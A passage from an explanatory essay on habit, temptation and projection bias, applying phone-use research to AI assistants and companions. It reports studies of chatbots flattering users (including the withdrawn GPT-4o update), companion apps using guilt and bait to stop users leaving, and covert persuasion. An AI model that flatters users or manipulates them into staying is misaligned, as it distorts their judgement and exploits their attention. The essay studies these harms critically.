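The last ingredient is projection bias, or choosing as if her future wants will be the same as today's. Its strength is α. If α is 0, she takes full account of how using the apps today will make her want them more tomorrow. If α is 1, she chooses as if her stock will never change. In that case she considers only the present period, and she stops when one more minute is worth nothing to her, which happens at

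x = (ζs + ξ − p + γ) ÷ (−η)

Suppose Ruth also has a free video app on her phone. The numbers here are invented. Her price slope (−η) is 1, so each unit of price would cut her use by one minute a day. Her habit effect ζ is 0.2, and half of her habit stock carries over (ρ = 0.5). The app's basic appeal is worth 80 minutes a day, and temptation adds 20. She has full projection bias.

In the first period she has no habit, so she watches for 80 + 20 = 100 minutes a day. That leaves her with a stock of 0.5 × (0 + 100) = 50, which adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes, and in the second period she watches for 110. In the third she watches for 116. Her use stops growing when the stock she gains in each period equals the stock she loses. With ρ at 0.5, this happens when the stock equals her use, so

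x = 0.2x + 80 + 20, which gives x = 100 ÷ 0.8 = 125

Without temptation, the same calculation gives 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 minutes. Temptation directly adds only 20 minutes, but it raises her steady use by 25 because the extra minutes build up a stock that makes her want still more. Habit adds another 20 minutes to the basic 80, but she would have chosen those 20 even without temptation.

The example also suggests how to detect a habit. If someone paid Ruth to watch 30 minutes less during one period, she would still watch 3 minutes less in the next period and 1.8 minutes less in the one after, even though the payments had stopped. Without a habit, she would go straight back to her old level.

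### The Digital Addiction experiment

Allcott and colleagues ran this test on about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. They recruited people through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

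A random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, compared with people who got no bonus. They still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, as we would expect if use were a habit.

The participants knew about the bonus three weeks before it began. According to the model, a person who took full account of her habit would have used the apps for about 16 minutes a day less while she waited, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn later. In the second half of the wait, when early confusion should have passed, participants cut their use by only about 2 minutes a day. They knew about the habit, since they had predicted fairly accurately that the bonus would go on affecting them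 after it ended, but they hardly acted on that knowledge, unlike the smokers who cut down before a tax rise. Allcott and colleagues estimate α at about 0.9, close to full projection bias.

To measure temptation, they gave about 60% of the participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. They chose this group at random, independently of who received the bonus. A change to a limit took effect only the next day, and most users could not override a limit immediately. Setting limits was optional and unrewarded, but the group still used the apps for 22 minutes (16%) less per day over 12 weeks. In the final weeks, 78% still had limits strict enough to restrict their use. Given a choice between the tool and various sums of money, the group's members gave up an average of $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks.

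People who had neither the bonus nor the limits used the apps for about 6 minutes a day more than they had predicted, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. Allcott and colleagues calculate from this gap that people underestimate temptation by about a quarter. They estimate temptation at $1.09 an hour, the charge that would bring people's use down to what they would have chosen in advance.

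The study's best-known result, calculated by putting these estimates into the model, is that participants would eventually use the apps for 48 minutes a day less if they had no self-control problems. The model therefore attributes 31% of their use to those problems. About half of the 48 minutes comes directly from temptation and the other half from the habit that temptation strengthens. Habit therefore roughly doubles the effect of temptation here, compared with raising it by a quarter in the invented example.

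### How far to trust the 31%

The experiment showed a fall of 22 minutes, and the rest of the 48 is a prediction. The effect of the limits shrank slightly over the 12 weeks, when it should have grown as people lost their habit. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this tension and suggest that people may have grown less motivated to use the limits, or that habit may respond differently to limits than to prices. But their main estimate assumes that the limits removed all temptation, and the true figure is higher if they removed only part of it. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried also gave larger effects.

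They list other reasons for caution:

- The study took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when most participants had more free time and used their phones more.
- The participants were not typical of American adults, although reweighting the results to match the population increased the estimated effect.
- The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and simply offering the tool would probably have done less.
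- The model leaves out the effect of one person's use on another's.
- The data do not reveal φ, so nobody knows whether a smaller habit stock would leave people better or worse off in the long run.

The bonus raised an index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Neither clearly changed happiness or life satisfaction. People spent about half of the time the limits freed up in other apps on the same phone.

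The limits are better evidence of people's considered interests than these mood scores. People chose them for themselves, gave up money for them and kept them for weeks. They still made that choice ahead of time, so Bernheim and Rangel's doubt about early choices applies here too. But if people had simply forgotten how much they enjoyed the apps when they set the limits, many would presumably have dropped them once they began to restrict their use, and only about 4% of the group permanently opted out of the tool.

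In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (June 2026) restated their findings for policymakers. They kept the 31% estimate but emphasised how much people differ. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers estimated the average loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to what participants gave up for the limits. That is about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of the value Americans get from a single platform run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. A service can therefore lead people to use it more than they want to and still be well worth having.

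The brief adds that the data come from adults and predate the boom in short videos. Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, studied a more recent product, an American drama series of 80 one-minute episodes that viewers unlock with tokens. Large packages of tokens cost less per episode, so someone who keeps buying small ones probably meant to stop soon each time. Bao calculates from these purchases that paying viewers intended to watch for 28 minutes but watched for 51. Viewers who bought the smallest packages between episodes 40 and 70 also overspent. They already knew the series well, so they had less reason than a newcomer to buy a small package to find out whether it was any good.

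Bao estimates that the pull towards the next episodes lasts 6.6 minutes on average. A one-minute episode ends long before the pull fades, and the viewer already feels drawn to the next one. In a simulation, lengthening the episodes to seven minutes reduced the loss from temptation by 17%. A chatbot also delivers its service in short pieces, and the user can easily ask for more after each one, but nobody has measured how long the pull of a chatbot lasts.

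### What the model would mean for an assistant

Unlike a video app, an AI assistant also does work and saves time. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, estimate from the browsing records of American households that generative AI made its adopters' productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. Screen time is therefore a poor measure of reliance. If the assistant halves the time Ruth spends on each letter and she hands over three times as many, her total time rises by only half. It could even fall while she stops writing anything herself.

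Each term of the model needs a new interpretation:

| Term | For a social media app | For Ruth's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Use (x) | Minutes on the app | The share of her messages and decisions that she hands over |
| Habit stock (s) | A feed that fits her taste, contacts who expect replies, a reflex of reaching for the phone | Her skill at instructing the assistant and its record of her life, but also her fading practice at writing |
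| Direct effect of the stock (φ) | Closer contacts or worse concentration | The value of what she has learned, minus the value of what she can no longer do |
| Temptation (γ) | Scrolling for longer than she planned | Pasting in a message that she had planned to answer herself |
| Underestimated temptation | Expecting to stop at ten o'clock | Expecting to write the next message herself |
| Projection bias (α) | Choosing as if tonight's scrolling won't make her want more tomorrow | Choosing as if writing will always be as easy for her as it is now |

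The habit stock matters most here. Learning to use the assistant well and forgetting how to write both make Ruth want the assistant more, so both would appear in the data as the same ζ. But learning makes her better off and forgetting worse off, and that difference belongs in φ, which the phone experiment could not measure.

The loss of a skill may also last longer than a habit of scrolling. Allcott and colleagues estimate that only about 30% of the habit stock for phone apps carries over from one three-week period to the next, but a person who hasn't written a difficult letter for three years may need much longer to recover the skill. In the invented example, if three quarters of the stock carried over instead of half, the same temptation of 20 minutes would raise Ruth's steady use by 50 minutes instead of 25. If more than five sixths carried over, her use would grow until she ran out of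 hours, much as it does above the tipping point in the theory of rational addiction. Nobody knows the carry-over rate for an assistant, so the phone results could greatly understate how much a small temptation would increase her use.

Temptation is harder to identify, too. Someone who hands over a task may be giving in to a passing wish to avoid effort, or she may be saving an hour she would have chosen in advance to save. Offering to pay her to stop wouldn't show which. She might refuse because the assistant is worth more to her than the money, or accept and give up something useful. Researchers would learn more by offering her a lock that keeps her from delegating particular tasks, because she has no reason to want one for work she is content to delegate.

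### What researchers have measured for AI

*Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence* (Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to putting a price on AI reliance. It surveyed 420 frequent users of AI tools, mostly university students in Bogotá. Each person chose repeatedly between keeping the tools and receiving a hypothetical payment to go without them for one, two or four weeks. The offers ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 Colombian pesos (about $2.40 to $24), payable immediately or after three months. The sum at which someone switches to the money indicates how much they value access.

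For immediate payment, the average switching point was only about 3,500 pesos for one week without AI and 1,700 for four weeks. Both are below the smallest offer, which suggests that many participants accepted even that. It is also strange that participants would accept less money to give up AI for four weeks than for one. Robayo-Pinzon and colleagues suggest that people value AI tools mainly for their immediate usefulness and that a longer period without them seems less pressing. A simpler explanation is that participants gave the choices little thought because nobody would actually lose access or be paid.

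The same participants scored an average of about 64 out of 160 on a questionnaire about AI dependence, which the researchers consider low. Their scores were not significantly related to the sums they asked for. If both measured the same attachment to AI, people with higher scores should have asked for more money. The questionnaire was adapted from a test of social media addiction and may not suit a tool that people use mostly for work and study. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, distinguishes dependence from addiction. Dependent people build a tool into their routine because it is useful, while addicted people lose control and keep using it even when it interferes with the rest of their lives. The model similarly distinguishes habit from temptation, but a single score can combine the two.

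Newer work has not filled the gap. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with participants a year after a 2024 experiment to see what predicts problematic use, but it measures that use with a survey scale rather than with prices or limits. Other studies offer hints about separate parts of the model.

There are signs that AI use can become a habit. Young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated AI dependence with constant use, efficiency and delegation, but also with fading abilities and a loss of confidence. In *Reassurance Robots* (2026), a study of online posts about obsessive-compulsive disorder, one person describes using ChatGPT first for homework and later to decide "what to wear, what to eat". People with this disorder are not typical users. The customer-service workers in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment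 at the Chinese company Alibaba, are perhaps more typical. They accepted the AI's suggestions in full more and more often during the trial, though 18% of those with access never used it. They may have formed a habit, or they may have learned that the suggestions were good. Removing the assistant for a while and then restoring it would have helped to show which.

Temptation is easiest to see among students. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), seven of the beginning programmers interviewed kept their AI use in line with their own values, mostly by setting explicit boundaries. Five used it in ways they thought undermined their learning. Several of those who limited their use had programmed before, while most of the others were new to programming and so had more to learn.

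Computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) went further, describing AI use that they did not want and felt powerless to stop. They did not speak of enjoying it, so they were hardly contented. Some also said that they had no other way to keep up with their work, which is a different problem from temptation. A student whose workload is based on everybody using AI might choose to use it even when planning calmly in advance. Her γ could be zero, and a lock would only make her fall behind.

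A student in *It's OK Because* (2026), a study of AI use in academic writing, gives the clearest description of something like projection bias. The student believed relying on AI was damaging their ability to talk to other people, but said of using it in the moment, "I don't think too much about that long term effect." The participants in the phone experiment also knew about their habit and ignored it.

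Apart from the Alibaba trial, these are all small interview studies or collections of posts, which cannot show how common such experiences are. No comparable estimate of habit, temptation or projection bias exists for an AI assistant. Even a trial in which people give up ChatGPT entirely does not show how much of their use they would have wanted, in advance, to avoid. To find out, researchers would have to pay people to hand over fewer tasks for a few weeks, follow them after the payments stopped, and offer them optional locks. They would also need to test how well people write and decide without help, before and after, because otherwise φ would remain unknown for assistants, as it is for phones.

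## How services come to be tuned to what users like at the moment

Companies keep changing their apps, and each change can make the apps more or less tempting, though the phone experiment treated temptation as fixed. Companies often choose between versions with an A/B test, which gives some users a new version, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups. If the new version raises engagement, the company keeps it and tests the next idea against it.

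Suppose the company behind Ruth's video app tries 100 small changes in a year and keeps the 20 that raise viewing time most. Some of the 20 make the clips more worthwhile. Others, such as cutting the pause between clips, make it harder for her to stop at ten o'clock as she planned. The company keeps both kinds because both raise viewing time, so the app comes to serve her impulses as well as her plans. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing which change had which effect.

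Programs that pick content for each user apply the same rule to single items. In April 2023 Twitter's program ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). One was whether the user would spend at least two minutes on a post. People spend time on posts that infuriate them as well as posts they value.

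### A model of users who watch more than they want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips, concludes that the guest loves them, and refills the bowl. The guest may have been hoping that someone would take it away. The paper's model assumes a company that wants only to make its users happy but can see only what they do, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

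The model treats a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. Each clip appeals to system 1 with probability p, and if it does, she goes straight on to the next. Otherwise system 2 decides whether she stays. After each clip, system 2 still wants more with probability q. A clip is worth v to system 2 on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. With every clip she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could have been doing.

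On average she watches 1/(1 − q) clips before system 2 has had enough, and then another p/(1 − p) because system 1 keeps going. This gives

clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which v is 2 and W is 1:

| | Original clips | Better clips | More tempting clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that system 2 still wants more (q) | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
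| Chance that a clip appeals to system 1 (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Clips before she has had enough | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Clips after she has had enough | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total clips watched | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Net benefit to her | 4 | 7 | 1 |

The company sees her viewing rise from six clips to nine in both cases, so it can't tell whether it has raised her benefit to 7 or cut it to 1.

If the company keeps making the clips more tempting, she watches more and more until p reaches 5/6, when she watches ten clips and gets no net benefit from the app. If p rises any further, she would be better off never opening the app, so she deletes it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation changes, the content people watch longest always leaves them with a net benefit of zero. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit "cold turkey", which must puzzle a company that has seen their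 engagement climb.

More tempting content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with temptation, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Ruth's net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p increases from 0 to 0.5, and falls to zero when p is about 0.9. She is best off watching six clips, but a company that maximised viewing time would have her watch between 13 and 14.

The model assumes that system 2's preferences determine what is good for Ruth. Sugden, who defended buying a cold drink on a whim, could ask why the extra clips add nothing to her welfare when she wanted each of them at the time. The phone experiment partly answers this, since many people gave up money to keep limits on their own use. The model also assumes that Ruth correctly predicts how long system 1 will keep her watching, but the phone users underestimated their temptation by about a quarter. Suppose she expects to watch four and a half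 extra clips but watches six. She keeps opening the app because she expects to be slightly better off, when it actually makes her worse off.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues looked for such a gap between engagement and people's wishes on Twitter. In February 2023, they had 806 American users install a browser extension that recorded the first ten posts the ranking program had chosen for them. They also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then viewed all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

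Overall, readers slightly preferred the program's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, they preferred the plain list of latest posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political posts the program chose expressed much more anger than those in the plain list (0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked feed led people to spend more time on the site.

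These results support the model only modestly. People did not dislike the ranked feed as a whole, and its posts made them a little happier on average. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and a quick judgment of a post is not the same as what someone would want after careful thought.

Ranking each person's posts by their stated wishes made the feed less angry and less partisan, but it had a drawback too. The feed became less partisan mainly because people had rejected posts from their political opponents, while hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

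### How training on approval produces flattery

A feed selects from posts that people have already written, but an AI assistant writes a new answer to every message, so users' approval can shape the answer itself.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, the company scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The last of these is an approval signal, a user's immediate rating or preference that a company uses to train or select a model.

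Rewarding an AI model for user approval can make it sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Suppose Ruth asks who was right in a quarrel with her sister. A frank answer scores 0.9 for quality but 0.5 for approval, because she hoped for a different answer. A flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If quality makes up 70% of the total score and approval the rest, the frank answer scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.69. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.70, and training then makes the model more likely to flatter all its users, even though nobody asked for this.

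### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered users, encouraged their anger, and urged them to act on impulse.

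Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

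This is unusually direct evidence of the selection process, since OpenAI itself describes releasing a worse model because it was popular. The explanation of what went wrong in training is less certain, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and outsiders can't check it. The flattery was blatant enough to cause a public backlash, but a model that flattered people a little less might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

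### Experiments with sycophantic advice

Less blatant flattery was common at the time. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. The study also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. These tests ran between March and August 2025, according to an earlier version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), so newer models may do better or worse.

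The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such advice affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned either a version instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified or one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

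On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right than people who talked to the critical one. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. They also rated the answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more, and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

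In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, between one and a half and two points. Some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. They trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply influenced them just as much. Across the study, participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of the letters they wrote to the other person after critical advice, compared with 50% after agreeable advice.

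Ruth asked almost the same question about her sister. If her assistant is like the agreeable version in these experiments, she comes away more sure of herself, less willing to apologise and more likely to ask it again. Of all the evidence on how companies tune their services, these experiments come closest to showing contented disempowerment, because people preferred the version that made them less willing to repair a relationship. People also tend to rate real conversations more highly when they let the assistant make personal judgements for them.

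The experiments probably overstate the effect of flattery alone. They had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the gap may therefore come from the critical version, which could have made people doubt themselves unfairly and resent the model for it. In the live chats, nobody knows who was at fault. The researchers had asked for ambiguous quarrels, so some of the people who came away sure of themselves may have been right. The imagined quarrels avoid this problem as far as the forum's verdicts were sound. All three experiments measured intentions after one exchange, and none followed people to see whether they apologised or came back.

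### Chatbots that respond manipulatively to goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. For each app, they ran 200 conversations in which a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure or bait to keep the user from leaving. Some chatbots protested that the user was leaving too soon, and one claimed to exist only for the user. The sixth app, a well-being service called Flourish, never used such tactics.

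The audit doesn't show whether anyone at these companies chose such replies. A model might learn them from training on engagement, or from stories in which lovers beg each other to stay.

To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes. After the neutral farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed an average of 16 seconds. After the most effective reply, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 more messages and stayed 98 seconds.

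That is the source of the study's headline result, that manipulation can raise engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is large mainly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral farewell. In absolute terms, people stayed less than a minute and a half longer. In a second experiment, the reply worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect does not seem to depend on a long acquaintance.

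Participants also rated how much curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment the reply made them feel. Curiosity helped explain why the promise of "one more thing" kept them in the conversation. Anger helped explain why they wrote more after each of the five manipulative replies, often to push back, but not why they stayed longer. Enjoyment explained none of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and some offered to talk later even after the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm.

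This evidence fits poorly with a scenario that depends on people enjoying AI services, because it shows that a company can raise engagement without giving people anything they enjoy. Heavy use therefore doesn't prove that users are content. If companies tuned their services to engagement alone, their users might become irritated, complain and leave, which would make contented disempowerment less likely.

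Approval signals are more dangerous in this respect, because they favour whatever people like. But people may also put up with things they don't particularly enjoy. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary app. People found the promise of "one more thing" more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it made them no more likely to say they would stop using the app or warn others about it. A loss of control might therefore go unopposed because people don't mind each small intrusion enough to object.

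### Whether services change what users want

So far, the service has adapted to Ruth's wants. An assistant that she consults every day for years might also change them.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) describes this problem mathematically. Researchers often model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world (S), the actions open to the AI (A), the probability that an action leads from one state to another (T), and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores each step. In this model, the reward function represents what the person wants and never changes. The paper replaces it with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ represents what the person wants at the time. The AI's actions can change θ, and therefore how those actions are scored.

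Suppose Ruth's assistant can either help her write to her sister or write the letters for her. At present, a year of writing with help is worth 7 to her and a year of having letters written for her is worth 4. But if the assistant writes them for a year, her wants change, and from then on she values the two at 3 and 9. Over five years, the totals are:

| Standard | Assistant helps her write | Assistant writes for her |
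|---|---|---|
| The wants she has now | 35 | 20 |
| The wants she would have after the change | 15 | 45 |
| The wants she has in each year | 35 | 40 |

An assistant that tried to satisfy whatever she wanted each year would write the letters for her, and she would come to prefer that. Judged by what she wants now, this is a bad outcome. But an assistant that always followed her present wants would count it as a loss whenever she learned to love something new. Carroll and colleagues compare eight natural definitions of what it means for an AI to act as a person wants, and find that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. The fox and the grapes raise the same problem, but here the fox's adviser can profit from changing the fox's mind about the grapes.

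Whether a company rewards a service for changing what users want depends partly on how long it waits before measuring the results. A thumbs-up for one reply rewards only that reply. If the company instead keeps whichever version has the most active users after a year, it will favour any version that has made people want it more. Drexler argues that developers can score a system on how well each option would turn out if the client chose it, rather than optimise its advice for acceptance, which gives the system no reason to influence the choice. Approval signals, by contrast, score the advice by whether the client liked it.

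Good evidence shows that chatbots can change people's opinions when they openly try to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with championship debaters, professional canvassers and others in nearly 19,000 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, even when the experts chose their own issues and could win £1,000. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

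Covert persuasion in everyday chatbot use had much less effect than a single openly persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 0.36, or 21 points.

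Eight weeks of access had about a tenth of the effect of one conversation, measured in standard deviations. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force people into a debate. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that political campaigns and intelligence agencies have access to this technology, yet there is no evidence of it working outside studies.

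These are good reasons to doubt that assistants are quietly changing people's political views, but they are less relevant to whether Ruth will come to want an assistant to write her letters. People may seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, whereas Ruth gets more practice at relying on one with every letter she hands over. The covert chatbot also argued against what people believed, while a service tuned to approval would mostly agree with them. A comparable study of preferences would measure how much people want to write and decide for themselves, before and after months of using an assistant that does it for them.

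### How business models push in different directions

A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has reason to care about viewing time or messages sent. A subscription company earns the same from Ruth whether she sends ten messages a day or a hundred, but a hundred cost more to process. It mainly needs her to renew. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, system 2 decides whether to use a service at all, so a renewal is better evidence of what Ruth wants on reflection than a long session. Milli and colleagues mention a recommendation method based on this idea that judges content by whether people return to the platform.

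The goodbye audit gives only limited support for blaming advertising for manipulative replies. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried advertisements and had the highest rates of such replies, at 59% and 57%. Chai also carried advertisements, but its rate was 13.5%, lower than the rates for Replika (31%) and Character.ai (26.5%), which carried none. All five sold premium features. Flourish, which gave no manipulative replies, had neither advertisements nor premium features. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a social purpose as well as profit. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of the business model from that of the app's purpose.

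Companies also lose money when customers leave, and companion apps already lose many of theirs in the long run. In the experiment with the imaginary app, people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 when the chatbot begged the user not to leave, and 74 when it pretended to hold them back by force, but only 43 when it promised "one more thing". If real customers behave the same way, the fear of cancellations would discourage the crude tactics but not the one that worked best. Bad publicity and lawsuits over addictive design have the same weakness, because they depend on somebody noticing a harm and objecting.

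Some companies say they want to resist these pressures. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back a model that behaved badly, even if users liked it in A/B tests. It had noticed that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and said this use would become a bigger part of its safety work. Cheng and colleagues (2026) doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, because users prefer sycophantic models and developers gain from that preference.

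The threat of cancellation also weakens as people come to depend on a service. Suppose Ruth learns that her assistant has been flattering her and considers cancelling. By now she finds it hard to write to her sister without help, so she renews. In the company's figures, her renewal looks the same as that of a customer who could easily write her own letters and is glad to save the time.

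## AI companionship, loneliness and compulsive use

Ruth used to ring her friend Maya after a bad day. Maya didn't always answer, sometimes had troubles of her own, and once told Ruth she was being unfair to her sister. Now Ruth tells an AI assistant about her day instead. It replies at once and usually takes her side, and she goes to bed feeling better. But she rings Maya less, because the assistant eases the loneliness that used to make her call.

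Many researchers worry that an always available, undemanding AI partner relieves loneliness now but weakens the motive to seek out people, who are slower to reply and less agreeable. A two-year study led by Aalto University found that seeking emotional support from an AI companion can pull people away from important relationships, according to the Finnish research institute HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), the researcher Yutong Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack", an appealing short-term fix that lacks what people need in the long run.

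The effect could also be the opposite. An assistant saves Ruth time that she could spend with Maya, and Ruth may be better company once she has calmed down.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults before running the experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Far more of them had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT than an app designed for companionship.

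### Relief now and loneliness later

AI companions can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people consistently felt less lonely just after using the companion. Feeling heard explained much of the relief, while distraction or talking about oneself did not fully explain it. People also underestimated this immediate benefit.

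But the relief may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-term students at the University of British Columbia. The researchers randomly assigned each student a daily activity for two weeks: texting a first-year student they didn't know, chatting with an AI "friend" called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Students reported less negative moods after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal. But at the end of the trial, only those who had texted another student were less lonely than before. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, while chatting with Sam was no better than journaling at easing loneliness.

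Both results can be true, because a companion might relieve loneliness for an hour every day without making the user less lonely after two weeks. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the trial, thinks that people need to give support as well as receive it. Sam's messages contained more signs of empathy than the human partners' messages, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person.

After the trial, students who had been texting a person were more likely to continue than those who had been chatting with Sam. This counts against the proposed mechanism, because the students did not drift towards the less demanding partner. The researchers also caution that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier. First-year students have many chances to meet others, and an AI companion might do more for an isolated elderly person.

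*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, how expressive the voice was, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any topic. An early version of the paper reported that people who used a voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed, but the revised analysis found no significant effects of any of these conditions. However, people who chose to use ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels.

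That last finding gets a lot of attention, but it is only a correlation. The trial did not assign people to long or short conversations, and someone having a bad month may use ChatGPT more because of it. Every participant used the chatbot, so the trial also cannot show whether using one at all makes people more or less lonely. Participants spent an average of only 5.3 minutes a day using it.

### Wanting a companion while liking it less

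Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to seek or continue it). The two usually go together, but a person can come to want something more while enjoying it less. Ruth might miss her evening chats with the assistant even if they had become dull. In the model of habit and temptation, too, past use can increase her desire for a service without making it better for her.

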